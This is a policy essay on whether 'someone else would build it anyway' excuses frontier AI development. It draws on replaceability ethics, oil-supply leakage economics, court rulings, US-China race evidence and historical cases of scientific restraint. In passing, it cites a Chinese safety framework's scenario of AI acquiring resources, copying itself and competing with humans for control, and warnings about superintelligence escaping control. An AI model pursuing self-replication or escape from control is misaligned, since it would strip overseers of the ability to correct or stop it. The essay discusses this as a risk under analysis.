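Withdrawing can matter a great deal even when the no-difference version of the argument is nearly true. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, an expected toll of 800 million deaths. If there is a 95% chance that an equally dangerous project would replace it, withdrawing still lowers the expected toll by 40 million.

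All these conditions assume that only one of us builds. If the rival would build whether or not I do, my staying adds a competitor to the race, which can change the danger in other ways.

### When the replacement comes later

Another developer may take months or years to replace one that withdraws, even if replacement is certain. Safety researchers can use that time to make the technology less dangerous, and governments can use it to pass laws or reach agreements that make replacement less likely. Even if the technology still causes a catastrophe, the delay will have given people more time to live.

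Suppose research makes the technology 10% less harmful each year. If the replacement acts T years after I would have, the expected harm is H2 × 0.9<sup>T</sup>. If H2 is 12, a two-year delay reduces the expected harm to 9.72. Withdrawing is then better than acting, even though the replacement is certain to act and, without the delay, would have done more harm than I would. The break-even delay is about 21 months. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would reduce the harm by only about 1.2%.

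Delay has drawbacks too. It postpones the benefits of AI along with the dangers, which matters to anyone with a disease that AI might help to cure. The yearly improvement depends on people doing the research, and a company that leaves the frontier may no longer have the most capable models to study. If the delay gives a more dangerous rival time to catch up, H2 rises, and a rise of 10% a year would almost exactly cancel the improvement in this example.

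### Who fills the job?

An employee thinking of resigning faces the same calculation on a smaller scale. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. But many people apply for such jobs, and if she turned hers down, the next candidate might save nine, so her taking the job would save only one extra life a week. MacAskill's deliberately cautious guess is that half the benefit of a typical charity job would happen anyway.

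MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie turned down a well-paid job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, someone else would take it, and the company would probably emit no less carbon dioxide. By taking the job and giving much of her salary to charity, she would make some people better off and nobody worse off. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill doesn't extend the argument to careers he calls reprehensible, such as guarding a concentration camp.

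An employer that chooses well hires the best candidate, which is why Sophie, the charity doctor, would save more lives than her replacement. For the same reason, someone hired for a harmful job could do more harm than her replacement, which is a weakness in the engineer's case. MacAskill thinks such extra harm is unlikely from the engineer, who cares about the climate and might even reduce emissions, and Schindler avoided it by doing his job badly on purpose. But if an AI company hires a researcher for her talent at making models more capable, she probably speeds up the work more than the runner-up would have, unless she holds back as Schindler did.

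MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than this. Benjamin Todd had already studied one complication in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). He called the comparison between a worker and her immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis". It ignores the "Iteration Effect", in which the replacement leaves another post, which someone else fills, and so on down a chain. His "Sophisticated Analysis" accounts for every step.

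The chain of replacements matters most when qualified people are scarce. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are AI researchers at three companies. Ann leaves the industry, Ben takes her job, and Cara takes Ben's. The figures for how much each person speeds up AI development in a year are invented.

| Post | Before Ann resigns | After Ann resigns |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Ann, 10 | Ben, 9 |
| Company B | Ben, 8 | Cara, 7 |
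| Company C | Cara, 6 | nobody, 0 |
| Total | 24 | 16 |

Ann's resignation slows AI development by 1 if we count only her own post. If we count the whole chain of replacements, it slows development by 8, because the industry has one fewer researcher. If a physicist from outside the industry took Cara's old post and contributed 5, the slowdown would be 3.

The effect of a resignation therefore depends heavily on where the chain ends. For a routine programming job, it probably ends soon with a qualified newcomer. For one of the few people who know how to train a frontier model, it is more likely to end with an unfilled post, at least until higher pay attracts more people and they learn the work. A company that replaces a star researcher within a week may have moved the vacancy to a competitor. In the example, most of the loss falls on Company C, so a researcher who worries about careless rivals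 also has reason to ask which company would end up short of staff.

If Ben's old job was testing models for dangers, Ann's resignation also takes him away from safety research. If Ann then joins a rival, she may speed up its work as much as she did her old employer's. If she instead goes to an evaluator, as Joe Benton did when he joined METR, she may take a place that another good applicant would have filled, which starts a second chain of replacements.

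### Barrels left in the ground

Supporters of oil drilling and coal mining have long argued that if one producer leaves fuel in the ground, others will replace all of it. Economists call this "perfect substitution". *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) explains why this claim conflicts with basic economics. When a producer withdraws oil that was cheap to extract, the price rises. Other producers then pump more, but consumers also buy less, for example by driving less or switching to electric cars. Replacement is complete only if consumers don't respond to the price at all, or if other producers can supply any amount without the price rising.

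The share that other producers replace is called leakage, L. It depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, η, is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage change in what consumers buy, and it is negative. The formula is

L = η / (η − ε).

Prest and colleagues collected 21 usable estimates of the demand elasticity, which average −0.33, and nine of the supply elasticity, which average 0.42. These averages give leakage of 0.42/(0.42 + 0.33), or 56%. To allow for uncertainty, they also drew 10,000 random pairs from the estimates, and the average leakage was 57%. Resources for the Future, the American research institute that published the study, gives the 95% range as about 36% to 79% in its brief *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon Emissions?*

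Other estimates are close to this. *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) modelled a cut in Norwegian oil production. In the model, other oil producers would replace 51% of the cut if OPEC countries behaved like ordinary competitors, and 55% if OPEC acted as a dominant producer. Some consumers would also switch to coal and gas, so global emissions would fall by only 35% to 38% of the carbon in the withheld oil. Even so, the cheapest way for Norway to reduce global emissions was to get about two-thirds of the reduction from extracting less oil. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2018 that each barrel the United States leaves undeveloped cuts world consumption by about half a barrel.

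These are estimates from models. As Prest and colleagues point out, nobody can observe which other well pumps an extra half-barrel because a well in New Mexico has closed. The studies may agree partly because they rely on similar evidence about how people respond to prices.

Prest and colleagues calculate the effect on the climate by subtracting L times the replacement's emissions from those of the withheld barrel. This is the comparison of H with r × H2, with L, the share replaced, in place of r. An average barrel causes greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 520 kg of carbon dioxide from extraction to burning. Withholding it saves about 220 kg after replacement. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes 650 kg, and withholding it saves about 350 kg if average oil replaces it, or 280 kg if other oil sands do. Withholding a barrel reduced emissions in nearly 99% of 1.53 million simulations.

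The exceptions correspond to the worse-actor version of the argument. Light oil causes about 500 kg of emissions a barrel, and oil sands about 650 kg. If only oil sands replaced light oil, withholding light oil would raise emissions once leakage exceeded 500/650, or 77%. That is inside the 95% range for leakage, so withholding light oil could do harm in this case. But Prest and colleagues consider replacement by oil sands alone less plausible than replacement by other light oil. A producer that defends itself by pointing to the dirtiest oil on the market makes the same mistake as a developer that compares itself only with its most reckless rival.

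Leakage also depends on what everyone else is doing. SEI's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits* describes an earlier study in which ending new leases on federal land cut emissions in 2030 by between 4 million and 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The low figure came from assuming that countries did little else about climate change, and the high one from assuming shrinking fossil fuel supplies and plentiful cheap renewable energy. In a simple model in Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals*, leakage disappears when countries cut supply and demand together by equal amounts. The American Economic Association notes that economists have often been sceptical of bans on extraction because companies seeking profit work hard to find substitutes. That is a good reason to expect high leakage from a ban on its own, but not to assume that leakage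 would be 100%.

### The defence in court

In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages US federal land, justified new coal leases by assuming perfect substitution, meaning that power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere if it refused the leases. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2017, in *WildEarth Guardians v US Bureau of Land Management*. The bureau had produced no evidence that other mines could easily fill the gap at a comparable price, and the court held that the assumption was irrational because it contradicted supply and demand. The Regulatory Review's *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (2021) argues that companies want federal land mainly because the fuel there is cheap to extract, so without it they would have to use more expensive sources.

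Two years later the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) cited that ruling in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*. Gloucester Resources wanted to open the Rocky Hill mine in New South Wales, Australia, to produce coking coal for steelmaking. The company used the no-difference version of the argument, saying that if Australia didn't meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, with at least the same emissions. It also used the worse-actor version, saying that emissions could rise because Australian mines work to some of the highest environmental standards in the world.

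Chief Judge Brian Preston rejected both versions and refused consent for the mine. Against the worse-actor version, he noted that experts for both sides agreed that other Australian mines, already open or approved, could meet the demand, so the replacement coal would come from mines with the same high standards. This is a good answer to the claim that the replacement would be worse, but it helps the company on how much coal would be replaced, since it suggests that others could easily supply it.

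On the no-difference version, Preston found no certainty that a foreign mine would replace Rocky Hill. India already taxed coal, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. The company had also given no evidence about prices or other sources of supply. A court in The Hague had rejected a similar excuse in 2018, when it ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions faster. It reasoned that otherwise every state could excuse itself by pointing to the others' inaction.

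Preston also thought the argument had a logical flaw. He held that if a mine's effect on the environment is unacceptable, the chance that some other mine would have the same effect doesn't make it acceptable: "The environmental impact remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused." This objection goes further than his other findings, because it would count against the company even if replacement were likely. It also doesn't depend on comparing H with r × H2, which shows only which choice leads to less harm.

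Lawyers have cautioned against reading too much into the decision. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7* points out that the court was deciding for itself whether this mine should go ahead, whereas many leading climate cases reviewed the legality of someone else's decision. Climate change wasn't the main ground for refusal, according to Thomas, Bateman and Reid (2019), in *After the (coal) dust settles*. But the court's reasoning spread, and in September 2019 a New South Wales planning commission rejected the large Bylong coal project on similar climate grounds, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources Case*.

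### Is AI like oil?

If replacement in AI were as incomplete as in oil, the developer in the first example should withdraw. With H at 10, H2 at 12 and 57% replacement, withdrawing would cut the expected harm from 10 to about 6.8. But AI differs from oil in some ways that raise replacement and others that lower it.

One difference makes replacement more complete in AI than in oil production, because a company that leaves AI frees its staff, chips and customers for its rivals, while oil left in the ground stays there. The company is partly like a country that cuts its own oil consumption. In a study of Norway, Fæhn and colleagues found that when the country used less oil, the price fell and other countries used 45% to 49% of what it had given up. If oil producers couldn't adjust their output, other countries would use all of it. Chip factories take years to build, so in the short run rivals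 could take most of the chips that a departing developer no longer wanted.

Software is also easy to copy. An oil company that wants to sell more has to pump more, often from more expensive fields. An AI company can serve the customers of a rival that withdraws by running more copies of a model it already has, as long as it has enough chips.

Oil and AI also differ in how their harm adds up. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to global warming, so if other producers replace half the oil that one withholds, they do roughly half the damage. But a single superintelligence that escapes control could be enough for a catastrophe, so one remaining determined rival might cause nearly all of the harm even if it does only a fraction of the abandoned work.

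Other features of AI make replacement less complete than in oil. Only a handful of companies can build frontier AI, while Prest and colleagues had data on 586 oil and gas fields. The knowledge this takes is scarce, and much of it comes from the leaders. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, so if it stopped, its followers would lose a source of ideas and a reason to hurry, which doesn't happen to other oil producers when a well closes.

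Leakage can be negative in AI, unlike in the oil model, where a higher price never makes other producers pump less. If rivals are building only because the leader is, as Firm L was, the leader's withdrawal would make them slow down or stop, and risk would fall by more than the leader's own contribution to it.

Replacement also depends on what the company gives up. If it stops selling a chatbot much like its competitors', they can probably replace it almost completely within weeks. If it is a year ahead and stops developing more capable models, nobody can replace that work at once, and the delay may do more good than the eventual replacement does harm. The company can lengthen the delay by keeping its researchers and chips and using them for safety research instead of releasing them to its rivals. Fæhn and colleagues mention a similar idea for oil, in which countries that want to protect the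 climate could buy foreign deposits that are barely worth exploiting and leave them in the ground, which would prevent leakage completely.

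## Would a rival really have done it?

Data on AI developers is not as good as the data economists have on oil, and nobody can observe what would have happened if one developer had stopped. We have only indirect evidence from what rivals were doing and why, and from what happened the few times somebody refused. This evidence suggests that a replacement is very likely when a paying customer wants something several firms can already make, and much less certain for work nobody has done before.

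### Was China racing?

In the American version of the argument, "someone else" is usually China. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods promising but probably inadequate. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Government plans concentrated on getting businesses to use AI, and there was no sign of heavy spending on a Chinese Manhattan Project. They concluded that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using fear of China to justify it.

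Ó hÉigeartaigh has also written that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and Rendall and colleagues quote this with approval. Some of those actors had money at stake. Transformer, in an article based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, reports that Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI one worth $249 million, in the years when their chief executives were warning about China. A financial interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and the article accepts that some of the people who say China is racing believe it.

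How the United States and China act is better evidence of whether they are racing than who says they are. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies have let anyone download many of their best models, which would be odd if China expected to rule the world by being the only country to have them. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

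All of this evidence is public, and a secret project might leave little trace in it. The evidence also mainly concerns the Chinese government, but the counterfactual premise holds if even one capable company would have built AGI. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has declared AGI the company's primary objective. So Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke have a strong case that Beijing was not directing a race to AGI in 2025, but a weaker case that nobody in China would have built it.

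### What Chinese officials and developers say now

Chinese developers have since become more open about their ambitions. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI (also called Zhipu), told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI systems that improve themselves. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

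Chinese officials acknowledge the danger of losing control of AI. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* describes a scenario, included since 2024 in the safety framework issued under China's cyberspace regulator, in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The September 2026 edition added that AI shows a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the article didn't call for slowing down. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that week, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but the Chinese record of the meeting gives little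 detail.

Many people in China conclude from the same dangers that they should hurry. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the American proposals for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) quotes him suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too, though he also acknowledged the need for balance.

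The premise looks sound for the next few months, because a Chinese company that thinks this way wouldn't stop tomorrow just because an American one did. But these people say they want to close a gap that American companies opened. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. By August, Z.AI said it had. If Anthropic had not built Mythos, Beijing would have had no such system to match, though we can only guess what Z.AI would have built instead.

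### How close are they?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14. The gap seemed to shrink during 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind the American frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the estimate in the week that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, topped a popular ranking of coding models.

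Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on a broader index by the firm Artificial Analysis, but by mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Estimates from the autumn seem to contradict each other. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where a DeepSeek model got 81.1 and one from Anthropic got 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from the Artificial Analysis index in late November, when the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one had 65. It estimates the gap at three to six months and says it could grow to nine. Much of the contradiction comes from the tests. The leaders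 already score above 80 out of 100 on LiveBench, which leaves them little room to pull away, so a harder test shows the distance better. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, which lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat.

On any of these figures, a capable rival exists and is less than a year behind. In 2022, a developer could not have made nearly so strong a claim about China. But people disagree about how much this should worry them. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead over China the United States would need before it felt able to slow down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no one had a clear answer, and that American policies imply a bigger lead is always better.

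She thinks people make up for the missing evidence by citing Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into AI. It trains many gifted researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If no lead would ever count as safe, the premise is no longer a forecast that evidence about China could disprove.

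### Does the follower need the leader?

A developer that stays seven months behind the leader may be about to overtake it or may only be able to follow, and it is hard to tell which until the leader stops. Chinese developers have always had an American model ahead of them, so their pace to date is weak evidence of how fast they would go alone.

One of several ways rivals can draw on the leader's work is distillation, in which developers collect a strong model's answers and train another model on them. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this aggressively to American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice was widely used in industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. But it also found that distillation can't reproduce everything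 a leading model can do and still requires computing power.

Some specialists doubt that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, matters so much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that those answers are a very efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but denies that they drive most Chinese progress. The scale also varies greatly between companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and Moonshot over 3.4 million. DeepSeek's use was so small that the article expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next major model.

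Ideas pass from leader to follower more quietly than answers do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with few chips to stay competitive: to innovate faster than its richer rivals, to replicate their innovations, and to train on their models' output. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking, though catching up can make it easier to leap ahead later. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, and Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever get ByteDance past it. (Another report gave his motive as avoiding trouble with the White House.)

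The leader also shows its followers what is worth attempting. A source told AI Under Heaven that without the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis, but ChatGPT convinced its head, Liang Wenfeng, that language models and AGI were a good bet. This is one anonymous person's guess about what would have happened otherwise, but it concerns the company that American politicians have cited most often as proof that China will build AGI regardless.

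Chinese AI companies also rely on American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that China couldn't keep up without American technology. US officials say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. If OpenAI or Anthropic closed, Chinese companies would lose new ideas, new AI answers to copy and a target to aim for, but not the chips, because Nvidia would still make them.

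If all the leading American AI companies stopped, Chinese companies would very probably reach today's frontier within a year, because they would still have today's models to learn from. How fast they would go beyond it is much less clear. DeepSeek has made real advances of its own, especially in getting more out of fewer chips, so progress would not necessarily end.

The answer matters for Amodei's rule that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because that rule treats the Chinese pace as fixed. Suppose the American leaders are seven months ahead and drop to half their speed. Followers who continue at full speed catch up after 14 months. But if the slowdown also slows the followers by a quarter, they need 28 months. Followers who could only copy the leaders would never get ahead.

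### Who took over Project Maven?

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google worked on it as a subcontractor. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June, the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Days later, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

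The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir took over much of the work in 2019, the defence start-up Anduril also won a Maven contract, and researchers later found subcontracts for Microsoft and Amazon in procurement records. In 2024 Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

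Anyone who told the protesters in 2018 that another company would do the work was right. The case is about as clear as such cases get, but a replacement was likely because a customer with a large budget wanted the product and went looking for a new supplier, and other firms could already do the image recognition. No customer ordered superintelligence from OpenAI, so if the company gave up, no customer would have to find another supplier.

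Even in this case, Google's refusal may have made a difference. Palantir's system does far more than label drone footage, so we can't infer from its growth how good Google's version would have been or how much sooner it would have arrived. Google, one of the world's strongest AI companies, also stayed out of weapons, at least officially, for more than six years.

### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

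In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks. The following January Pete Hegseth demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic agreed to everything except the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop both exceptions, and Amodei refused.

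Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline.

OpenAI stepped in very quickly, but the terms it agreed to matter as much as the speed. Its contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it still kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on automated decisions with high stakes for individuals. To enforce these limits, it relied on references to existing law, running the models only in its own cloud, and involving its own staff with security clearances. Critics replied that limits defined by existing law and policy forbid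 only what the government has already forbidden itself to do. After several days of protest, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI might have signed a looser contract if Anthropic's refusal hadn't put surveillance on the front pages. In that case the refusal made the replacement less harmful without preventing it, which lowers H2 from the previous section. Or OpenAI might have asked for the same limits anyway. No one outside the negotiations can tell which is true, and perhaps no one inside them can either.

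The dispute is also a limited test of the premise because Anthropic wanted to keep the work and refused only some of its uses. Amodei even promised to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier, which removed the delay that a withdrawal can cause.

### Did the people who feared the race start it?

For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the "someone else" was a company that people with similar fears had created or encouraged. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said a year later that AI was his number one risk for the century. OpenAI began as an answer to Google, DeepMind's owner, and Anthropic as an answer to OpenAI. Musk, who had helped start OpenAI, set up xAI as a rival to it in 2023. That year Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision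 to start OpenAI.

After ChatGPT appeared, some critics of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic argued that if all three shut down, nobody would necessarily take their place. The companies' founders had set out to build AGI when most researchers found the subject embarrassing and investors expected little from it. Large technology companies and armed forces wanted narrower tools. Without people who believed in AGI, businesses might still have built it, but less directly and perhaps decades later.

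A commenter on a forum post by Akash wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race". The commenter argued that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. The comment also mentioned a professor at Peking University who had just urged China's leaders to commit fully to beating the United States to AGI.

However, most of what was needed to build a good chatbot already existed elsewhere. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had trained a very large model called Wu Dao. Chips were improving each year for reasons that had little to do with AGI. Someone else would very likely have built good chatbots by now.

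Google kept its language model LaMDA from the public, partly out of concern about its possible responses, and hurried out a rival product only after ChatGPT succeeded. The Chinese model Wu Dao came a year after OpenAI's GPT-3. Without OpenAI, others would probably still have had the technology, but the rush to sell it and the vast investment that followed could easily have come years later, a delay that matters a lot in an argument about risk.

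The critics' case was stronger in the 2010s than it is now. Meta, xAI, Alibaba and Z.AI all pursue AGI today, so closing three companies would no longer remove most of those who believe in it. The founders who said that someone else would build it may have been wrong at the time, but they may since have helped to make the claim true.

### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He hated the idea of an atomic bomb, but he feared that Germany would build one and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt. He no longer had a reason to be there, and he left on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on grounds of conscience.

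The project succeeded without him, testing a bomb in July 1945, and in August American aircraft dropped two on Japan. This is about what one would expect when one physicist leaves an enterprise employing more than 100,000 people. His departure couldn't influence many others, because the authorities made him agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

We can learn more from Rotblat's story about the premise that a rival would act than about replacement. "If we don't, Hitler will" had persuaded many of the scientists to begin. It had been false since about 1942, when the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and by the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence of that. Yet nearly everyone carried on, and only Rotblat left because the premise had proved false. Writing in 1985, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious to see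 whether the bomb would work, while others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats the Manhattan Project as a warning, noting that key participants came to regret their work. It also notes that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI, and recommends that any government AGI project devote significant intelligence resources to finding out how far China has progressed.

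The Soviet Union did build a bomb, so the Americans who said "someone will" were right in the long run. But Klaus Fuchs and other spies had sent Moscow details from inside Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without copying, and historians usually estimate that copying saved them a year or two.

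### Experiments that scientists put off

Biologists have several times refrained from work that they knew how to do, or soon would. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers splice genes from one organism into another. The signers feared creating new germs by accident. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which became looser as fears faded.

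That was a short, mutual pause with a promised end. The field was small, a few public funders provided most of its money, and companies had hardly entered it. The pause shows that competing scientists can stop together without a treaty, but not that they could have stopped for ten years, or when whoever started again stood to make billions of dollars.

Human cloning is a longer test of the argument. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many people expected a cloned baby soon. Scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos for stem-cell research in 2013, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. A company linked to a religious sect claimed a human birth in 2002 but never produced any evidence. Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, though for years anyone tempted to make one could have said that someone else would. Many countries forbid it,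 and there is little to gain, since would-be parents have easier options. A scientist who tried would risk seriously harming the child and ruining their own career.

Restraint in gene editing failed once, but the failure didn't set off a race. An international summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start pregnancies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 a Russian biologist announced plans to produce gene-edited babies too, but didn't go through with them. Commercial interest has since revived, and in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was among the backers of Preventive, a start-up researching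 embryo editing.

In the most recent case, scientists acted before the technology existed. Mirror bacteria would be built from molecules that are the mirror images of those in all known life. Because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, such bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal *Science* and urged others not to create them. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Her decision shows that researchers sometimes abandon promising work. But a mirror cell was probably at least a decade away and had no market, so she and the others gave up much less than an AI company would by stopping.

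These cases refute the general claim that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the first company to advance can earn enormous sums and a working product is immediately useful to almost everybody. A single defector in AI could also do far more harm than He Jiankui, whose experiment put three children at risk.

### A treaty that one side broke

The Soviet biological weapons programme comes closest to what American officials fear from China. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned them but had no system of inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands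 of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

In this case the United States stopped and the Soviet Union went on, as one would expect from the premise. We don't know what the Soviet government would have done if Nixon had kept the American programme. It might have built even more. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. Without inspections, Soviet officials couldn't see that the Americans had withdrawn, so the episode can't show whether they would have responded to a stop they could see.

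Giving up biological weapons didn't ruin the United States, even though the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them through Biopreparat. Nixon's advisers thought these weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, so giving them up made sense whatever the Soviets did. Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine can't say the same about superintelligence, because in their view one undetected secret program would be enough to lose everything.

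## If someone else would do it anyway, is doing it excusable?

Suppose the counterfactual premise is true, and if I refuse the work, somebody just as capable and careful will do it tomorrow with the same results. Few real cases are this simple, but the no-difference version of the argument assumes that they are. Is it all right for me to do something that I agree nobody should do, if someone else would certainly do it in my place?

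The main example in the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation in *Etyka*, Glover, 2003) is a scientist who goes to work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that someone will also always be willing to work as a hired killer, run a gas chamber or torture prisoners for the police, so if the excuse works for the scientist, it seems to work for them too. Most people won't take it seriously in those cases, but Glover thought it very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

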